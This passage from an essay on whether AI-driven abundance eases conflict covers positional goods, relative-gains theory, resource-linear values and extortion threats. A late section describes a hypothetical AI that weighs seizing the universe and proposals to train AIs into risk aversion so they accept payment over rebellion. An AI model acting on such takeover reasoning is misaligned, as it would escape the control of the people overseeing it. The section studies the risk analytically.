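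The two definitions cover different goods. A seafront plot is positional in Hirsch's sense even if its owner only wants to swim. Ordinary housing is positional in Frank's sense even though builders can always build more. Both definitions apply at the top of any ranking, because only one house can be the largest in town.

When everyone becomes richer, people who want such goods bid against each other. If all incomes rise a thousandfold, the same people get the same seafront plots at a much higher price. If nobody restricts access, crowds spoil the place instead. When employers choose the best-qualified applicants, people study longer to get the same jobs. Hirsch thought this effort was largely wasted.

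Drexler expects conflict to fade partly because people can satisfy some of their desires completely. Hirsch agreed that growth satisfies basic needs, but expected people to then want superior jobs, land for leisure and status symbols, so disputes over distribution would return. AI might make some of these goods less scarce. The economist Roy Harrod listed mansions with large staffs among the pleasures most people could never have, but robots could change that. Robots could not create more historic coastline, though people might come to accept a good imitation.

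This kind of scarcity weakens the argument from abundance even if nobody cares about status. Suppose A and B have logarithmic utility and spend half of their resources on goods that AI can multiply and half on goods in fixed supply. Prices adjust until each party's share of the fixed goods equals its share of total resources. If A takes 90% of resources instead of half, A gets 1.8 times as much of everything, which still adds 0.588 to A's utility. But with an even split, a thousandfold expansion adds only 3.45 to each party's utility, instead of the 6.91 it would add if AI could multiply all goods. The gain from the larger share is then 17% of the gain from expansion, instead of 8.5%.

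### Caring about the ratio

A party that wants to be ahead for its own sake is harder to satisfy. Let x₁ be A's resources and x₂ be B's, and suppose A's utility is

α ln x₁ + (1 − α) ln(x₁/x₂)

The weight α is how much A cares about its own resources, and 1 − α is how much it cares about the ratio of its resources to the other side's. An even split gives a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the shared gain from expansion is only α ln G. Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 adds 0.588 to the logarithm of A's resources and ln 9 ≈ 2.197 to the logarithm of the ratio, so A gains 0.588α + 2.197(1 − α) whatever the value of G.

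The table shows our own calculations for a thousandfold expansion. In the last column, both parties return to today's equal holdings if a bid for 90% fails.

| α | Extra from 90% | Shared gain | Extra ÷ shared gain | Highest chance of failure A should accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 6.91 | 8.5% | 8% |
| 0.84 | 0.85 | 5.80 | 15% | 13% |
| 0.67 | 1.12 | 4.61 | 24% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 3.45 | 40% | 29% |
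| 0 | 2.20 | 0 | no shared gain | any |

If α is above zero, a large enough expansion still makes the extra gain from a larger share small compared with the shared gain. But with α = 0.5, the total would have to grow more than a hundred trillion-fold to bring that extra gain down to 8.5% of the shared gain. With α = 0, every gain for A is an equal loss for B, so growth in the total makes no difference.

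Caring about the ratio also makes investing in threats more attractive. In the earlier case, fallbacks don't grow with the total, the total is 1,000 units, and A doubles its fallback from 1 to 2. With α = 1, A's share rises to 52.5%, and A would give up at most 4.8% of today's resources for this. If both parties have α = 0.5, Nash's solution gives A 60.4%, and A would give up as much as 26%. With a total of a million units, it would still give up as much as 19%. Each side minds the other's gains, so both gain less from agreement, and a given improvement in A's fallback matters more. If the parties instead arm for a contest over the whole total, each spends 43% of today's resources with α = 0.5 and a third with α = 1, whatever the size of the total.

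### How much people care about rank

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey that many later studies copied. They asked 257 people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, the respondent earns $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the second, the respondent earns $100,000 and others earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, accepting half the income in order to earn more than others. Under the formula above, the first world is the better choice for anyone whose α is below two thirds.

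How much people care about rank depends on the good. According to *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that quotes several of these surveys, respondents cared most about rank in attractiveness and intelligence and least about rank in vacation time. In a 2005 survey by the same pair, health and safety were among the goods for which rank mattered least. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, found mostly similar results in France. So if much of the AI surplus takes the form of longer and safer lives, people may compare themselves with others less than they do over income.

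Larger samples give lower figures than the Harvard survey. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between €3,000 a month while others get €2,000, and €4,000 while others get €6,000. Only 32.8% chose to be ahead, although this choice costs a quarter of one's income, instead of half as in the Harvard survey, and makes sense for anyone with α below 0.74. The figure was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one. People who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose the relative advantage in income, which suggests that the question does measure concern for relative position.

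A survey of 4,934 Americans gives a direct estimate of α. The survey, reported in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025), independently varied a person's income, the average income in the country, and what others believe the person earns. Since people may not admit to envy, participants predicted what most others would choose and earned a bonus for being right. On average, they would give up 0.164% of their own income to lower other people's by 1%. This makes α about 0.84 in the formula, which is the second row of the table.

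Participants would also give up 0.259% of their income for others to believe they earn 1% more. Bottan and colleagues estimate that privately knowing one is richer is at most 19.3% as important as having others think so. Some participants would have paid to raise other people's incomes, perhaps because richer neighbours pay for better public services. The choices were hypothetical, and the estimate depends on people projecting their own wishes onto others.

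The economist Bryan Caplan goes further in *People Barely Care About Relative Income* (2025), disputing the common view that rank explains why growth doesn't seem to make countries happier. Stevenson and Wolfers's comparison of up to 155 countries also counts against a very low α. If people cared only about their rank within their own country, average satisfaction would be about the same in rich and poor countries, but it rises steadily with national income.

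These findings are harder to apply to governments, because the respondents were comparing themselves with people in their own society. If the United States got 90% of the AI surplus instead of half, and spread it evenly, no American would move up relative to another. A government that cared only about its citizens' standing among their neighbours would therefore have no reason to want the larger share. But leaders who compare themselves with other leaders might have an α well below their citizens'. The finding about appearances suggests that some of the desire for relative position is a desire for prestige, and a government may be able to get that more easily from a visible achievement, such as a Moon landing, than from 90% of the world's resources.

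### Wanting rank for security

A state can also want to be ahead because it fears what a richer rival could do. In the late 1980s, scholars of international relations began a long argument over whether this fear prevents states from cooperating. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed that states care mainly about their own gains and that international institutions can help them gain more. Realists replied that each state also worries about how much its partner gains.

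Joseph Grieco made the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Grieco wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V)

A state that would gain less than its partner should refuse a deal if k is greater than V/(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds the gap. Suppose A and B each start with 50 units and B is offered 40% of a total of 100,000. B would gain 39,950 and A would gain 59,950, so B should refuse if k is above about 2. If B is offered only 10%, the threshold falls to about 0.12. If the shares stay the same, further growth in the total hardly changes either threshold, because V and W grow in nearly the same proportion.

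Snidal (1991) objected in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern for relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation mainly when there are only two states, where it can turn their relationship into a prisoner's dilemma. With more states, the concern matters less, because a state that refuses a profitable deal with one rival falls behind all the others. Two states far ahead of everyone else in AI would be close to Snidal's worst case. If several states or companies stayed close to the leaders, refusing a deal would do a leader more harm.

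Robert Powell's "Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory" (1991) attributes k, states' concern for relative gains, to their circumstances rather than their tastes. In his model, states want only to improve their own welfare, but a state that gains more from cooperation may be able to use the difference to attack its partner. States refuse deals that would give their partners an advantage if fighting costs little enough to make an attack worthwhile, but the same states can cooperate if fighting costs too much.

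The contest formula from earlier sections can illustrate this. Suppose A and B each have 1 unit today, and a deal would raise the total to 2,000 units, none of which they can get without it. Both have logarithmic utility, and ruin counts as 0 and life today as 6. After the deal, A may attack. Small advantages in resources affect the odds of winning as much as Hwang estimated for the Second World War, and the loser is ruined. B should refuse any share that would make an attack worthwhile for A (own calculations):

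| Part of the total that war destroys | Shares that B should refuse |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% to 24% |
| 5% | 5% to 23% |
| 10% | 11% to 20% |
| 12% or more | none that improve on today |

If war destroys 5% of the total, B should refuse a tenth of it, even though that share would make B 200 times richer, because A would attack if B accepted and would almost certainly win. If B's share were below 5%, war would cost A more than B has, although few governments would rely on that for their safety. B's wishes are the same in every row, but if war destroys 12% or more, B can accept a tenth without fear of attack. A millionfold expansion would only lower the 23% to about 20%.

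In the fairness model used earlier, B refused any share below about 24%, nearly the same threshold, but for a different reason. A government that turns down a fifth of a vast surplus might be resentful or afraid, and the refusal alone does not show which. The motive matters because strong defences would persuade a frightened state to accept, but not one that wanted to be ahead for its own sake.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. He thought Powell's model was constructive but incomplete, because states have other reasons to watch their partners' gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post written for students, agrees with Powell. It adds that a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of states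 that can destroy each other, since there may be no second round in which to retaliate.

Even when war is unthinkable, a state has reason to watch a partner's gains, because military strength affects peaceful bargaining. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states that arm to deter attack, to take territory, and to influence how other disputes are settled. They can agree to limit this competition only up to a point, because each must stay strong enough to make an attack unattractive. Arming for deterrence is expensive, which makes the status quo less attractive and war more tempting. Costly wars would therefore reduce the fear in Powell's model without removing the reason to invest in threats.

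### Cheap force and advanced AI

For decades, nuclear weapons have made war between great powers far too destructive to be worthwhile. By Powell's reasoning, this should have made unequal deals between them easier to accept. Advanced AI could reverse this if it let one state disable its rival's weapons before the rival could use them. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, which amounts to assuming that one side could use force without suffering much in return. In that case, even two governments with no interest in rank would have to care a great deal about who was ahead.

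Fast growth could also reduce the lasting economic damage of war for the victor, who would recover sooner. Leaving aside deaths and any loss of control of AI, an economy that doubles every year can replace a loss of 12% in about ten weeks. Fast growth could therefore make shares matter, even though it is supposed to make them unimportant.

How others see a state's lead also depends on what the state can do with it. A country that spends its extra wealth on medicine and entertainment is less frightening than one that spends it on robots that could serve as soldiers. But a general-purpose economy run by AI can switch quickly from one to the other, so its neighbours would have to consider its total resources as well as its present army.

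### Drexler's reply

Drexler concedes that concern for status can limit how far goals align, but thinks a vast increase in resources would mitigate this "to some degree". A society can keep its unequal wealth ratios and still give everyone a high standard of living. In the 90/10 division of 100,000 units, for example, B would be 200 times richer than today.

This reply works well for the party at the bottom. With α = 0.5, B would prefer a deal to no deal if it got at least about 2,200 of the 100,000 units. Even a B that cared nine times as much about the ratio as about its own resources (α = 0.1) would accept a third of the total. Countries that are far behind today and don't expect to catch up could therefore welcome the expansion without insisting on equality first.

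The reply is much less reassuring when both parties expect to be first. A high standard of living would not console a government that already took it for granted, and each would gain more by moving from second to first than by accepting second place. Solnick's later research, which the University of Vermont summarised as "just ahead of the Joneses", suggests that many Americans would be happy with a narrow lead. If states felt the same way, each would need only 51% of the total, not 90%. But they cannot both have 51%, so even with such modest demands, neither could offer a division that the other would accept.

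Two states that both want to rank first could take turns, or each could lead in a different field. The surveys provide some evidence that people care more about rank in some things than in others, so one state might accept a smaller economy in return for leading in space exploration or culture. Dividing fields this way works only if the two states want to lead in different things, so it fails if both want power over the other.

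## Values that never run out of uses for resources

A party that doesn't care about rank can still be hard to satisfy if it always has a use for more resources. Under *resource-linear* values, twice the resources are twice as good, however much the party already has. This corresponds to γ = 0 in the utility formula, where a party should accept up to a 44% chance of ruin to get 90% of a vast total instead of half.

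### Who might hold such values

Total utilitarians judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. If resources can support more people living good lives, a second galaxy full of such people is worth as much as the first, so a total utilitarian who is neutral about risk has linear values.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that selfish people can have linear values too. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000 copies. Others might collect galaxies or want ever more shrines to themselves. An ideologue who wants every world to live by one creed has a use for each additional world.

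Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives two arguments for linear values, both of which apply mainly to altruists. The first assumes that the value of helping people here shouldn't depend on how many people live in distant galaxies or lived in the distant past. Given some standard technical conditions, it follows that the value of a population at any given level of wellbeing rises in proportion to its size. The second allows value to taper off, but only with the total amount of good in the universe. If that total is already a million units and value is its logarithm, adding 2,000 units is worth 1.999 times as much as adding 1,000. A government that cares only about its own citizens has no reason to accept either argument.

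### How wealth can make a party linear

Such values can matter later even if a party doesn't live by them today. Most people have some wants that taper off quickly, such as comfort, and others that taper off slowly or not at all. While they are poor, they spend nearly everything on the first kind. As they grow richer, they gain less and less from extra comfort, until they would gain more by spending on a want that never tapers off. Forethought concludes that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go to whichever preferences taper off most slowly.

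Forethought writes such a person's utility as f(x) + y, where x is spending on goods that taper off and y is spending on goods that don't. For example, take

ln x + 0.000001y

At today's holdings (x = 1), another unit of x is worth a million times as much as a unit of y, so nobody would notice the preference for y. The marginal value of x is 1/x, which falls to 0.000001, the value of a unit of y, when x reaches a million. After that, every extra unit of resources goes to y.

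To see how such a party would bargain, it is simpler to let every unit serve both purposes. With ruin at 0 and life today at 6, as in the earlier thresholds for racing, utility is

u(x) = 6 + ln x + 0.000001x

The table applies this formula to three earlier problems (own calculations). In each problem, A and B both have this utility and hold 1 unit apiece today.

| Enlargement factor | Highest chance of ruin A should accept for 90% instead of half | Share of today's resources each spends in a contest over the whole total | Most A would give up today to double a fixed fallback |
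|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4% | 33% | 4.4% |
| 50,000 | 3.6% | 34% | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 6% | 50% | 7% |
| 10,000,000 | 21% | 85% | 25% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 44% | 99.8% | 29% |

At first, the party behaves almost as if its utility were logarithmic, and abundance makes it more cautious. It is most cautious when resources have grown about 50,000-fold. Beyond a millionfold, it becomes steadily more willing to gamble, and at a billionfold it behaves almost as if its utility were linear. The argument from abundance therefore holds for a large surplus but not for a far larger one. If the economy doubled every year, the party would be most cautious after about 16 years and would behave as if its utility were nearly linear after 30.

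A weaker linear preference only delays the change. If the weight were a billionth instead of a millionth, the highest acceptable chance of ruin would be about 5% after a billionfold expansion and 44% after a trillionfold one. The result also changes little if A must choose one purpose for each unit. With the weight at a millionth, the limit would then be 3.9% instead of 6% after a millionfold expansion, and still 44% after a billionfold one.

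### What very rich people do now

Today's billionaires offer a rough test of whether wealth shifts people's spending towards goals with slowly diminishing returns. Forethought estimates their combined wealth at about $16 trillion and assumes that it earns 5% a year after inflation, or $800 billion. Billionaires give around $50 billion a year to philanthropy, about 6% of that income.

Forethought estimates the $50 billion from the giving of people with more than $30 million, who donated about $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth, so Forethought assumes they also gave about a quarter of the money. It adds that philanthropy might make up 20 to 50% of what billionaires spend, because they reinvest most of their income.

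Forethought takes the 6% as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth would not make people much more altruistic. The figure is even weaker evidence about linear values in general. A patient person with linear values would reinvest most of their income, but people might also do so out of habit or for an heir.

Billionaires may also not be rich enough for the test. If about 3,000 of them share the $800 billion, each receives roughly $270 million a year, nearly 7,000 times the $40,000 that an average American consumes. In the example above, someone that rich would still spend nothing on the linear goal.

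People might instead divide their spending in fixed proportions. When they learn that charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought, they rarely give away a much larger share of their income, which suggests that they set aside a certain fraction for good causes regardless of how much good it does. If both kinds of spending have logarithmic utility and the fractions stay fixed, total utility remains logarithmic at any level of wealth, and the change in the table never happens. The evidence from billionaires fits this explanation as well as it fits Forethought's.

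### The same bargain at two dates

If a party's values shift in this way, the result of a bargain depends on when it takes place. Suppose A has the mixed utility above, B's utility is linear, and they divide a total of 20 million units according to Nash's solution. If they bargain today, when each would have 1 unit without a deal, A gets 21%. If they wait until each would have a million units without a deal, A gets 47% of the same total (own calculations).

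A settles for less today because it has so much to gain from becoming comfortable, and B can exploit its fear of losing the deal. Once A has a million units, it no longer needs the deal to be comfortable, so it holds out for more almost as stubbornly as B does. Forethought likewise argues that, in Nash bargaining generally, people with mixed preferences might get most of what they want from an early bargain but would be much harder to satisfy once they were rich.

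So B should want to bargain early, while A should want to wait, provided A can grow rich without a deal and B doesn't use the delay to build up its strength.

### Deals between linear parties

Trade usually works because each side gives up something it values less than the other side does. Two parties with linear values may have little to trade, because each can turn any galaxy into what it wants most.

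Two sides whose values never run out of uses for resources could still gain from a use that serves both. In one of Forethought's examples, one side cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, and they create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Suppose this compromise gives each side 60% of the value it would get from using all the resources in its own way. Dividing the resources evenly would give each side only 50%. If fighting caused no damage, either side would prefer to fight for everything only if it had more than a 60% chance of winning.

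Forethought notes that even a perfect compromise between two parties can only double what each gets from an even division. A compromise is likely to be far from perfect if each side wants something very specific, even if their values are similar. For example, two people who both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

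With few gains from trade to protect, parties divide resources mostly according to strength. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* notes that compromises between value systems inevitably favor the more powerful side. It adds that two fully informed states should prefer negotiating a division, roughly in proportion to each side's chance of winning, to fighting. If they divide 2 billion units this way, each percentage point added to a party's chance of winning is worth 20 million units. A linear party that owns 1 unit today would spend all of it to gain far less than one percentage point.

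Linear parties can gain much more from trade if there are many of them and they share even a weak preference. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. If they all switch to the shared good, they produce a million galaxies' worth of it, which each person values a thousand times as much as one galaxy of their own simulations. With only two parties, both gain only if each values the shared good more than half as much as its own favourite. Such a deal therefore offers little to two rival superpowers, unless their citizens also have a say in how to use the resources. The deal also needs taxes or some other means of enforcement, because each person would do even better by keeping their own galaxy for simulations while everyone else switched.

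### Parties that need only a little

A party with limited wants is much easier to reach a deal with. Forethought imagines a majority that would be content to turn the Milky Way into a pleasant place to live, while a group of total utilitarians takes all the other galaxies within reach. Both sides would then get nearly everything they want.

Nash's bargaining solution supports this. If A has linear utility, B has γ = 2 and each has 1 unit without a deal, B gets about √S units of a total S. When S is a billion, B gets about 31,600 units, or 0.003%, which takes it 99.997% of the way from its no-deal utility to its maximum utility.

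The two sides may also want different resources. Some people might care especially about our solar system or want resources soon, while others wouldn't mind waiting or going far away. Forethought expects linear parties to be more willing to accept risky claims, such as claims to distant galaxies that aliens might already occupy. Parties with tapering values would rather have a guaranteed share near Earth. The two sides could trade such claims long before anyone reached the galaxies.

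A still has a reason to invest in threats under this easy bargain. If A could cut B's fallback from 1 unit to a hundredth of a unit, B would accept about 3,200 units instead of 31,600. A would gain 28,400 units, which is 28,400 times what it owns today, though a negligible part of a billion. Because A's values are linear in resources, it values each of those units as much as its first. B may therefore have to defend itself against A's threats even if B is nearly indifferent to the size of its share and A would get almost everything anyway.

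### Threats to create what others find terrible

The threats considered so far put a party's own resources or safety at risk. If a party also cares about what happens elsewhere, an opponent can threaten to make the world worse by that party's standards. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Even if Bob gives in and no animal suffers, his resources may go to uses he thinks worthless.

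Forethought worries more about threats to create something bad than about threats to destroy or withhold something good, because the former generally give more leverage for the same resources. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats. If bad things count as much as good things that take the same resources to make, the future keeps 98% of its value, since there are 99 units of good and 1 of bad. If bad things count a hundred times as much, there are 99 units of good and 100 of bad, so the future's net value is negative.

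Abundance makes these threats easier to carry out and more frightening. Suppose B has γ = 2, so its own consumption can never add more than 1 to its utility, and each unit A spends on cruelty lowers B's utility by 0.001. Today, A has 1 unit, and B would give up 0.1% of what it owns to stop A from spending it this way. After a thousandfold expansion, A could spend 1% of its 1,000 units, or 10 units, and B would give up as much as 91% of its own 1,000 to prevent this. After a millionfold expansion, 1% of A's resources would be 10,000 units, and B would accept being left with a tenth of what it has *today* to stop A from spending them on cruelty (own calculations).

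This reverses one of the main results of the argument from abundance. A party with γ = 2 has almost no reason to make threats in a rich world, but if it also cares about cruelty elsewhere, it becomes more vulnerable to threats as its opponents grow richer. Whether an opponent would exploit this depends on what it wants. After the thousandfold expansion, the ransom would add less than 0.0005 to A's utility if A also had γ = 2, so A would have little reason to accept any danger to get it. If A's utility were linear in resources, the ransom would be worth about 900 times what A owns today.

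These figures depend on B believing the threat and being willing to give in. If A knew that B would never give in, A would gain nothing by making the threat. But B would have to keep refusing while A carried out some of its threats, which may be especially hard for a party that cares deeply about preventing cruelty.

Working together may also expose people to these threats. When many people pool their resources to promote something they all value, a single threat against it puts pressure on all of them. Forethought doesn't think this would leave them worse off overall by their own standards, but it might be bad for those who care more about preventing bad outcomes than about achieving good ones.

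Laws against extortion might help, but it is hard to decide what they should cover. Most legal systems punish threats of violence, but Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money and say that he will otherwise be sad, even if this distresses her. Forethought, which says it has not studied the problem in depth, doubts that parties with very different values would readily agree on a system that reliably prevents harmful threats, or that such a system would be stable. Little public research exists, partly because people who study such threats fear that publishing would make the threats more likely.

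### AI systems as parties

An AI system could also have linear values. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its utility is linear, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. It might not believe such an offer, and if people honored it, the AI would soon be in a good position to take the rest.

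The paper therefore suggests training AIs to have utility of the form

1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This curve levels off even faster than the one with γ = 2. An AI with this utility would prefer a 51% chance of receiving $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. The method fails if the AI thinks that its rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay.

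Current AI models have no consistent attitude to risk. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) asked models to choose between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. On average, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, while the newer GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, as close to the risk-neutral value of 10 as the test could measure. In this sense, newer models behave more as if their utility were linear.

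But when the bets were in dollars, the four frontier models grew more cautious as the stakes rose. To avoid an even gamble between $5 million and $15 million, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 15% of its expected value, as would a person with a γ of about 1.1 whose whole wealth was at stake. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up 24%, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.9, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 8%, or a γ of about 0.6 (own conversions). In the mixed-utility example, by contrast, the party becomes less cautious as it gets richer, though that change occurs at sums far larger than $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what an AI does when it acts on its own.

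Developers can try to change an AI's utility curve, which nobody can do with a state. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they had such a description in front of them. The training worked well on the two Gemma models but improved the two Qwen models much less. When the question format changed, though, the best-trained versions of the Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down good bets. Nobody can safely give an AI a real chance of taking over, so no experiment can show whether trained risk aversion would last if an AI had one.

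### How soon such values could matter

Governments and companies will probably negotiate the first agreements about AI, and few of their leaders seem to want galaxies. Forethought calls values on a cosmic scale "very unusual" today, but expects them to become more common as people grow richer and use AI to think through what they want. It guesses that for every person with altruistic preferences at the time of bargaining, about ten will have roughly linear preferences of some kind.

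People with linear values may also end up with more of the resources, because they have more reason to save and are readier to take risks that pay off on average. If one group's wealth grew by 5% a year because it saved more, and another's by 3%, the ratio of the first group's wealth to the second's would grow nearly sevenfold in a century. This matters little for a government making decisions in the 2030s, but it might matter for its successors.

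Vast gains are also worth less to most people if they are far away. Other galaxies are millions of light years away, and most people care less about what happens in the far future. To a linear party that discounts the future at 2% a year, a billion units that arrive in a thousand years are worth about 2.5 units today. This doesn't apply to a party that gives the future full weight, as many total utilitarians do. Some large gains are also nearby. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people now use, and the Sun gives off about two billion times as much as reaches Earth. If energy sets the limit, a millionfold expansion would require collecting sunlight in space, but not leaving the solar system.

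An early deal could settle each side's share of resources before anyone's values change. Forethought adds that people may be more willing to agree on a fair procedure now, before they know what they would want after long reflection. In a separate paper on early agreements, Forethought argued similarly for dividing resources before either side knows who will be stronger.

How well this works depends on how far ahead the parties look. Suppose two states with the mixed utility can either split the total evenly or enter a contest that leaves the loser with 1 unit and the winner with the rest. If they expect a thousandfold expansion, each prefers the split unless its chance of winning is above 91%. This threshold is still 90% for a millionfold expansion but falls to 50.5% for a billionfold one (own calculations). States that think only about the next decade or two could therefore agree to a split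 even if one were well ahead. States that foresaw a billionfold expansion, and cared about it, would agree only if they were almost evenly matched or if fighting would destroy much of the total.

The agreement would also have to last after the shift. A state that gladly signed when it expected a thousandfold expansion, and later had a billion units, would value another billion almost as much as everything it already had. If it could then safely take its neighbour's share, its change of values would give it a reason to break the treaty.
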